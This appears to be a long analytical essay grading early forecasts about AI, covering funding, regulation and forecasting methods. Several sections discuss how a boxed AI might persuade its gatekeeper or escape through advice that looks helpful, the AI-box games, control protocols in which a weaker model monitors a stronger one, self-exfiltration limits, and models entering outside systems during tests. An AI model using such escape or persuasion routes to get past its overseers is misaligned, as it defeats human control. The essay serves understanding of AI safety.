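The open-source prediction was only partly right. Developers share much of their infrastructure, including PyTorch, a library many of them use to train networks, but the most capable models are proprietary. The Plan's "nightmare" was that someone would patent an algorithm every AI needed and block the project for twenty years. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019, but its rivals kept building transformers.

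### Investors and directors

Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit to build the AI, with money from foundations and Silicon Valley millionaires. He doubted that a venture capitalist would ever fund an attempt to end "the human condition", whatever the likely return. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave it about $130 million. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. Yudkowsky's forecast about investors was wrong, because they were willing to fund a project that might make money meaningless.

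He also worried that a board of wealthy donors who had thought the Singularity sounded exciting would lose their nerve or begin to meddle when the engineers announced that the AI was ready. He wanted the engineers to be able to tell such a board, "We'll pack up our code and leave," so he proposed making the code public and giving staff contracts that let them resign together without penalty.

OpenAI's employees made nearly the same threat in November 2023. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees did not need public code because Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

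Yudkowsky was right about how much power a united staff would have, but he saw it only as a protection, because he assumed that the engineers would understand the danger better than the directors. The same power would also work against a board that had good reason to stop a dangerous project.

### The sealed computer

Some people on the mailing lists thought who built the AI mattered less if the builders kept it contained. They proposed an AI box, a sealed computer that could affect the world only through one text channel to its programmers. The programmers would question the AI and let it out only when they were convinced it was safe.

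Yudkowsky (2002) set out his reply as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002. He accepted that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a person. But he argued that a "transhuman" AI, one that thought faster and better than people, would talk its keeper into opening the box, and that no amount of engineering would help, because "Humans are not secure." His opponent in the dialogue answered that a person can always say no, and that he couldn't imagine any words that would change his mind.

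The opponent's position has a weakness that doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. The programmers wanted to interview the AI to decide whether to release it, so the gatekeeper had to be someone a good enough argument could persuade. A gatekeeper who would refuse whatever the AI said would be secure, but the interview would then be pointless. The box works only if the gatekeeper finds true arguments for safety more convincing than false ones, even when the false ones come from an AI much cleverer than he is.

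The AI might also escape without persuading anyone to release it. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would give its guards advice that looked helpful and would also set it free. A keeper who never acted on anything the AI wrote would avoid this, but would again have no use for the AI.

### Five games

Yudkowsky offered to settle the argument about persuasion with a game. He would play the AI and a sceptic would play the gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to release the AI, and Yudkowsky would pay him $10 if he kept to that decision.

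Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and let the AI out. David McFadzean played in July for $20 and also let it out. After these games Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The person playing the AI may lie and use any argument, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words does not count. He may be as stubborn or illogical as he likes, and may drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking.

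Other rules help the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and the players assume it works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that a week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult a friend or a committee. The AI player also decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI, including an inspection of its source code.

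The players may reveal only the result. Yudkowsky explained that if people read the transcripts, they would say they "wouldn't have been convinced by that" and keep believing they were immune. Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in the box. He proposed that future gatekeepers answer questions in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm they were.

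Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were curious rather than convinced that the AI had no chance, but the money tempted him, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

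Three wins are enough to refute the claim that someone who has firmly decided to keep an AI in a box can't be talked out of it over a text channel. If a human persuader can sometimes do this in an evening, a much better persuader with months to try should succeed more often.

We can learn very little from the games about how often it would work. Three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if Yudkowsky had picked the gatekeepers at random, which he did not. He won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games, but this is weak evidence that higher stakes made people firmer. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would win both low-stakes games 3/5 × 2/4 = 30% of the time.

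The secrecy causes a worse problem, because without the transcripts nobody can tell whether the winning arguments worked only because it was a game. A gatekeeper in the game knows that he is talking to Yudkowsky and that giving in won't affect the world, which might make him careless. A real gatekeeper would have more to fear, but a real AI could also offer him a cure that worked. Readers also have to take Yudkowsky's word that he followed his own rules in the first two games, which he played before he had written the rules. He was frank about all this and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

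Other people have since played with mixed results. Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player failed to get out against a gatekeeper who found the whole thing uninteresting. A reader of that last report said he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible and that he would sleep on it and ask some other clever people. The game's rules forbid this, although it is the most obvious precaution that a real laboratory would take.

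Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but said he had no time to do it. A committee's rule for opening the box could matter a lot. Suppose each of three gatekeepers would independently give in with probability 0.6. If any one of them can open the box, the AI gets out with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If all three must agree, the probability is 0.6³, or 22%. Real committee members would talk to each other and might fall for the same argument, so the benefit of requiring unanimity would be smaller.

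Experiments with actual AI now provide better evidence about persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds of conversation, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Text conversations had therefore weakened firmly held views. But the AI was mostly giving people accurate facts, which is much easier than talking someone out of a duty.

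In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer assigned to test Google's language model LaMDA, became convinced from their conversations that it was sentient. He found a lawyer to represent it, published transcripts against the company's wishes and lost his job. As far as anyone knows, LaMDA had no plan, and it was much weaker than current models. One man's reaction doesn't show how often people would react this way, but at least the transcripts are public.

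Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI far beyond human ability, so it is still unresolved. He was arguing against a proposal to keep a capable AI behind a single text channel until its developers were satisfied that it was safe. Developers have not done this, so anyone who expected them to was wrong.

### Developers opened the box themselves

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 over the internet in June 2020, first to approved customers and from November 2021 to almost any developer in the countries it served. It released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and in March 2023 gave it plugins that could search the web, run programs and order groceries. Hobbyists soon turned GPT-4 into an agent with internet access. One of them let the agent online without any persuasion from an AI and told it to destroy humanity. The agent searched for information on nuclear weapons and posted some threats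 on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI let people buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025. A year later it launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

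The companies had ordinary reasons to do this. A model that nobody outside can use earns no money, and one that can't send an email is a poor assistant. Millions of users also find faults that a small group of testers would miss. When the releases began, the models were plainly less capable than people at most work, and even Yudkowsky had said that a box might hold such an AI. Each new model was only somewhat better than one already in public use, so there was never an obvious time to start isolating them. The man in the 2011 audience foresaw this more clearly than either speaker.

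In April 2026 Anthropic made a partial exception. It judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to go on general sale, and gave it only to selected organisations to use in securing their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. But Anthropic was restricting who could use the model, whereas the programmers of 2002 wanted to limit what the AI itself could reach. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with additional safeguards.

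Some containment exists. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system, and many products require the user's approval before they spend money. In May 2025 Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights of its most capable models. The weight files are so large that the limit gives staff time to notice someone copying them. It is mainly meant to stop theft, but it would also slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

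Researchers have also replaced the lone gatekeeper. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its users. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs, and GPT-3.5, which they considered too weak to plot against them, scored each program for suspiciousness. People then checked the few most suspicious programs. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because the AI can't hold a long conversation with the person who decides. But it depends on the weaker model detecting what the stronger one has done, which becomes harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

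Containment has sometimes failed even where developers intended it. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had entered real outside systems during tests that year.

### Profit, rivalry and the missing guarantee

Bostrom argued in 1998 that people would almost certainly choose to build superintelligence once they could. Each step towards it would be worth taking for the better software, better medicines and relief from dull or dangerous work it would bring, and armed forces would want AI as well. He saw no point along the way at which opponents could plausibly argue "hither but not further". He expected these incentives to easily overpower any resistance up to human level.

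Beyond that level he was less sure, because people might see AI as a threat to human survival. If someone could guarantee that superior machines would never harm humans, people would build them. Without a guarantee, he wrote, "they will probably be created nevertheless", because some people would not mind if machines gradually replaced humans, and others would want the profit or power too much for a ban to be agreed and enforced.

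The forecast could have been wrong, because people sometimes hold back from risky research. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules, and many countries have banned cloning human beings. AI developers had a similar opportunity in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on to train much more powerful models without a guarantee of safety.

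Bostrom was right about the military motive too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

By 2026 some of the companies' leaders publicly favoured slowing AI development. In September subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued four of them, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could discuss safety. Bostrom had listed profit, curiosity and ideology among the obstacles to a collective decision, but not competition law.

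His forecast held in part. Companies have built systems of rapidly growing power without any guarantee of safety, and for the reasons he gave. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody knows whether people will stop before building it. He deserves moderate credit, because Vinge had argued five years earlier that automation's advantages were so great that a country that banned it would just let someone else get there first.

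### Opposition and bans

The Plan's political forecast is more specific than Bostrom's. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the Singularity, either from deep moral conviction or because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He hoped politicians and the public would pay no attention until it was over, but admitted this was probably impossible. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He considered bans on government funding and rules requiring public disclosure more likely.

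No country has banned AI research. Italy came closest to banning a leading product when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the privacy regulator objected to its use of personal data. The European Union has prohibited certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, but not the research behind them.

Yudkowsky's forecast about regulation was partly right. He expected disclosure rules, and some now exist. A Californian law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. He also expected bans on government funding, but governments became eager customers instead. The disclosure prediction is the most impressive part of the forecast, because AI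 companies had hardly anything to disclose in 2000.

Yudkowsky was right that the public would be uneasy. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. But the strongest complaints are more practical than he expected. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Yudkowsky did include truck drivers who had lost their jobs in a long list of groups whose reactions the project would have to consider, but he did not foresee the data centres. He had dropped an earlier plan to run the final program across the internet partly because it would be a tempting target for regulators. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is at least as tempting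 a target.

In the Plan, Yudkowsky proposed storing copies of the work in several countries so that, if laws turned hostile, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He saw "some slight chance" that legislators would drop a ban if they realized it would only send the industry abroad. He underestimated how influential that argument would become. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to override state AI laws, partly because they would weaken American companies against Chinese ones, and fear of losing to China has since become a standard objection in Washington to regulating AI.

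A ban is still possible. Yudkowsky's forecast applied only if the Singularity did not become a major public issue, and after the 2026 elections it is hard to argue that it hasn't. A future American ban would therefore not contradict him, but his forecast no longer gives any reason to think one is unlikely.

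## Which ways of reasoning held up, and why

Yudkowsky based his forecast about bans on a guess about what voters and legislators would want, and his forecast about modules on a theory of the mind. The early forecasters used at least six kinds of reasoning, including these two. Here is a typical claim based on each.

| Way of reasoning | Claim | Forecaster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | Supercomputers will reach 10¹⁷ operations a second between 2015 and 2024 | Bostrom, 1998 | Held |
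| Analogy with the brain | A large network with little built-in structure can learn general abilities | Bostrom, 1998 | Held |
| A theory of how minds must work | Simple principles and a lot of hardware will not produce AI | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Failed |
| A plan for one's own project | The institute's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020 | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Failed |
| Comparison with past economic growth | Within a century, the economy may start to double in days | Hanson, 2000 | Still open |
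| Argument from incentives | People will probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee of safety | Bostrom, 1998 | Held in part |

The sample is small and lopsided. Bostrom made three of the six claims, all in one paper, and none of them has failed. Yudkowsky and his institute made the two that failed. We can't tell from the table alone whether a claim held up because the way of reasoning was good or because the person was careful, so it helps to compare how the same person did when he argued in different ways.

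### Why the six claims fared as they did

Bostrom's hardware forecast extrapolated a trend that people had measured for decades. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes "grind", where hard work and money reliably bring progress, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Its best example of grind is Moore's law, because the efforts of a great many engineers average out to steady growth. But a forecast based on a reliable trend can still fail if the forecaster adds assumptions to it. Kurzweil assumed the doublings would come faster and faster, and his forecast of a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain by 2020 failed.

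Bostrom correctly inferred from the brain that a general learning process was possible, since one patch of cortex can take over another's function. He went wrong when he used the brain to choose among methods. He preferred Hebbian learning to backpropagation, and he expected AI to need further advances in neuroscience. A working example proves that a problem can be solved, but other solutions may not need the same parts.

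Yudkowsky's theory was better at describing minds than at ruling out ways to make them. Trained networks contain specialised parts that depend on each other, and hand-typed knowledge failed for the reason he gave. But to rule out simple methods, he needed a theory of how the parts of a mind can come about, and his was mostly about what the parts are. He also had no way to discover the mistake, because nobody built the system he described.

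Forecasters did worst when they relied on plans for their own projects. De Garis's billion neurons and the Singularity Institute's AI both missed their dates completely. By about 2005 Yudkowsky had moved on to an unpublished successor to the five-level theory. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes him telling would-be programmers that the new theory might let the project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Planners understand their own intentions much better than the obstacles, and they have to sound hopeful to attract money and staff.

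However, some people have forecast well from their own plans. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found the leaders of AI companies only a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well. Like de Garis and Yudkowsky, these leaders were forecasting their own projects, but only the leaders already had a method that worked and could check how fast it was improving with each new model.

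Hanson concluded from economic history that progress comes in many small pieces and that rivals copy each other, which fits the AI industry of 2026 well. Economic history is good evidence about how inventions spread, a subject that a theory of a single mind leaves out. Hanson also used the same history to forecast an economy that doubles in days, but nobody can grade that forecast yet.

Hanson's method is weaker evidence about dates, because he had only a couple of past jumps in growth to work from. Armstrong and colleagues test such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the ancient Greeks had begun a slow industrial revolution, or a Europe without much coal had begun one late, Hanson's method would have given a different date for the next jump. Moore's law passes this test more easily, since it is hard to imagine a lasting technological society with free markets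 in which computers did not keep improving.

Bostrom's argument from incentives required only that profit, rivalry and curiosity continue to motivate people, and they did. But he could not work out from general motives who would try to slow AI down, or whether they would succeed once machines were clearly superhuman.

### How other people have graded forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Those dates often differed by fifty years. They cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of a "Moore's law hence AI" argument, in which AI arrives when computers reach some key speed. They objected that such arguments work only if AI needs no new insight, which forecasters often failed to show. This is a little harsh on Bostrom, who discussed where the insights would come from, although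 he called his date for them a wild guess.

Both the 2012 and the 2014 papers used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of that kind. Todd reports that AI solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Years of grind, in the form of bigger computers and longer training runs, had helped produce a machine capable of insight. Moravec's habit of tying AI's abilities to hardware therefore looks better than it did in 2012, though people still needed some insights to build the machine.

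The 2012 paper's best-known finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like other people's. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, this finding resulted from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority as recording whether an expert had made it. As a result, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, but the 2014 paper came out before anyone noticed it and repeats the finding.

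The 2014 paper's study of Kurzweil is more reliable. The researchers split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In his own reviews, Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential trends deserved more attention than his personal judgement. His predictions for 2019 did worse, and volunteers rated about half of them plainly false.

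A score of 42% is hard to judge because a forecaster can raise the percentage by predicting easier things. The blog Cold Takes, which reviewed predictions by science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, found no clear benchmark for accuracy, so it judged how hard each prediction had seemed instead.

Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's record for a narrower purpose. He wanted to know how far people should defer to Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk from AI, so he collected earlier forecasts that had been dramatic and overconfident. In one, from 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default kill everyone. Others came from the 2008 debate, where he expected a small team with little computing power to set off an enormous jump in economic output.

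Garfinkel's best criticism is of Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky had argued that the design of a mind need not be very long, because a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepts that this is plausible but points out that computing power could still be the main obstacle. That is roughly what happened. The code that defines GPT-2 is short, but training its successors took some of the largest computers in the world.

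Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in the essay. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that a list of failed predictions favours people who never say anything bold. Ngo would rather correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general view considerable weight.

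Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually good probabilities. Another commenter explained that the probabilities affect how much other work is worth. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered plague makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, but if the figure is below 50%, work on plagues keeps more than half its value.

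Ngo is right that saying nothing is an easy way to avoid mistakes. But originality doesn't explain the whole difference between the forecasters, because Bostrom was also saying new things in 1998 and made fewer badly wrong predictions. He gave ranges and labelled his guesses as guesses, while de Garis and the young Yudkowsky were much more confident about what they could build.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, compares whole pictures of the future instead of single forecasts. He thinks Yudkowsky's picture has held up poorly because it combined a very fast takeoff, inefficient brains and a mind made of evolved modules, and each idea depended on the others. In his view, Moravec and Kurzweil did better. They saw the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain that owes most of its power to language and culture, so they expected AI to extend a growth process that was already under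 way.

The success of models trained on human writing and the failure of hand-designed modules both fit Cannell's account. His judgement on takeoff is premature because its later stages haven't happened. He also makes Moravec's version of takeoff sound gentler than it was. In Moravec's 1999 equations, computer speed reaches infinity in a finite time once computers do the research.

### Do measured quantities beat theories of mind?

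One explanation for the results in the table is that people can forecast things they can measure, but not minds. Armstrong and colleagues offer a reason from research on experts, who tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Anyone who forecast supercomputer speeds could check the new ranking every six months, whereas Yudkowsky could wait years without learning anything about his five levels.

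Each man's own record also supports this explanation. Bostrom predicted processor speeds well but wrongly judged that backpropagation would not scale. In 1999, Yudkowsky correctly reasoned from the amount of work involved that building AI would take an industry. He abandoned that forecast when a new theory convinced him that a small team could do it.

The explanation has exceptions. De Garis's target of a billion neurons was measurable, and he still missed it. Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would be especially good at programming came from his theory of how minds work, and it held up. A measurable quantity helps with prediction mainly when many people have been pushing it in the same direction for a long time.

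Even then, the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but by September 2026 the score was 94%. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one.

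He had also misjudged what steady progress on such a test looks like. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Four more doublings would take a score of 4% to 64%, whereas four more gains of two percentage points would take it only to 12%.

Some recent forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking, by 20 percentage points. The disagreement with Todd probably comes partly from who answered and when, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong as a general rule.

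What people can measure also differs from what they want to know. Bostrom's successful forecast was about supercomputers, but any date for AI also depended on much shakier guesses about the brain and software.

### Is it safer to say what is possible than how it will happen?

The forecasters were generally right that machines could do far more of people's intellectual work than the AI of their time did, and they mostly disagreed about how to build them. In 2000 a well-informed person might have listed five ways to build a general AI: designing its modules, entering its knowledge by hand, using artificial evolution, scanning a brain, or training a neural network. At most one or two of these methods could produce the first general AI, so most people who named a method were bound to be wrong.

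Broad predictions therefore did better partly because more outcomes would make them true. "Some method will work" is true if any of the five succeeds, which covers more cases than "training will work." Counting successes without adjusting for this would reward forecasters for saying less. Bostrom deserves more credit for predicting a learning network than for his general confidence in AI, although he was wrong about how it would learn.

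Claims that something is impossible are riskier still, because a single counterexample refutes them. Yudkowsky denied that any combination of simple principles would produce general abilities, including combinations nobody had invented, even on machines a million times faster than those he had used. Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised early AI, made a similar mistake. Armstrong and colleagues consider his 1965 attack astonishingly perceptive about why the AI of that time would disappoint, but he also suggested that digital computers were close to their limit.

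### Can arguments from incentives ignore the technology?

Bostrom's forecast about incentives would have been much the same if people had built AI by evolution or by scanning brains. Vinge made a similar argument about competition between countries without committing to one method. Not relying on a particular method looks like a strength, since almost everyone was wrong about some technical detail.

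This way of reasoning failed twice. Moravec was right that nobody would pay for one very expensive artificial human, but he overlooked that it could be copied. Yudkowsky doubted that venture capitalists would fund the Singularity, and didn't foresee that a half-finished AI could bring in billions of dollars by writing emails and computer programs.

Both men needed to know what builders could sell before their AI was finished and what a second copy would cost. Bostrom avoided the problem by making the broader claim that each step towards superintelligence would be worth taking. He didn't say which step would be most profitable or who would fund it. An argument from incentives can work without technical detail when every plausible version of the technology is profitable, but it seldom can when the question is who will build the technology or how.

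### Hindsight and a small circle

People came up with all three explanations after seeing the results, which weakens them. Six claims can succeed or fail in 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so if each outcome were a coin toss, a worthless rule written down in 2002 would have had about a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. But someone who tries dozens of rules in 2026 can expect to find one that fits.

The results also depend on which claim represents each way of reasoning. The first row of the table would have failed if the example of a trend had been Kurzweil's $1,000 computer, and the third would have held if the example of a theory had been Yudkowsky's forecast about programming. Plans are the only category where another typical claim, such as de Garis's, would not have changed the result.

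The forecasters also influenced each other. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI by where they came from. Eighteen came from members of a close-knit group of futurists, formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, or from people who corresponded with them. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews. Contractors working with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser suspected that people from other circles would have found quite different forecasts.

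A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* forecasts all have the same correlation *r* with each other, their average is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. Eighteen forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 18 / 9.5, or about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who read the same mailing list and extended the same trend in computing power were probably making many of the same mistakes.

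### Right for the wrong reason

A simple way to check whether a forecaster was lucky is to correct one of their false premises and work out the prediction again. If the new prediction is less accurate, the forecaster was lucky.

Bostrom predicted in 2000 that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second before 2019, and one did in June 2018. The prediction came true because two errors offset each other. His starting speed for 2005 was too high, and his doubling time of two years was too long. Correcting either error alone makes the forecast worse. From the actual speed in November 2005, 10¹⁷ is about 8.5 doublings away, which at his rate takes 17 years and gives a date in late 2022. Keeping his starting speed but using the actual doubling time of 17 months gives 2014 or 2015.

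His 1998 forecast for the same speed passes. He started from a measured speed and allowed for doublings every 12 to 18 months, and the actual doubling time was about 15 months. He extended the same trend in 2000, but relied on a manufacturer's overly optimistic plan for a machine it had not yet built.

Bostrom's prediction of a learning network only partly passes the check. Correcting his mistakes about Hebbian learning and neuroscience doesn't change his main conclusion, because the evidence from ferrets and blind readers supports general learning of any kind, Hebbian or not. His date of 2012 fails because it was a date for advances in brain science that deep learning turned out not to need.

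### What a careful reader could have known in 2002

Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed in the 1950s and 1960s, when several founders of AI expected human-level machines within a few decades. He guessed that with less than 15 hours of reading, mostly guided by the optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He found Dreyfus's criticism persuasive when he read it, but admitted he would never know how it would have struck him if he hadn't known what happened over the next fifty years.

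Armstrong and colleagues are less hopeful that readers at the time could have told whom to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, included some of the best computer experts alive, and their plan was sensible and well organised. Dreyfus was an outsider with no training in the subject. By any reasonable standard, a reader should have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, even though that would have turned out to be a mistake.

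A reader in 2002 had some better evidence to go on. Bostrom's trend was four years old and easy to check. His two rates implied that the fastest supercomputer would run at between 12 and 34 trillion operations a second by June 2002. Japan's Earth Simulator took the lead that month at about 36 trillion, slightly above the higher figure. De Garis's deadline of 2001 had passed without a billion-neuron brain. Yudkowsky had moved his date forward by two years without a working program to justify the change.

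The reader could also have checked whether the parts of each argument could be tested separately. *Futurism's Track Record*, a later essay on forecasting, recommends building numerical models even when their author doesn't believe the results, because other people can then criticize and improve particular parts. Bostrom multiplied figures for neurons, synapses and signals, so anyone who doubted one figure could replace it and see how much the predicted date changed. *Levels of Organization* is far more detailed about the mind, but a reader who doubted one of its levels couldn't tell how much of the prediction depended on it.

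Other signs would have misled the reader. Goertzel and de Garis had much more experience of building AI systems than Bostrom, a philosopher. Agreement within the circle was weaker evidence than it seemed. Yudkowsky's paper might have impressed anyone with its length, its ingenuity and its many sensible warnings about other people's overconfidence.

A reader who looked for checkable numbers, ranges and modest conclusions would have been led to Bostrom's paper. It was the best guide available to how much computing power AI would need and to the general idea of a machine that learns. But the reader would also have come away with the mistaken belief that backpropagation doesn't scale.
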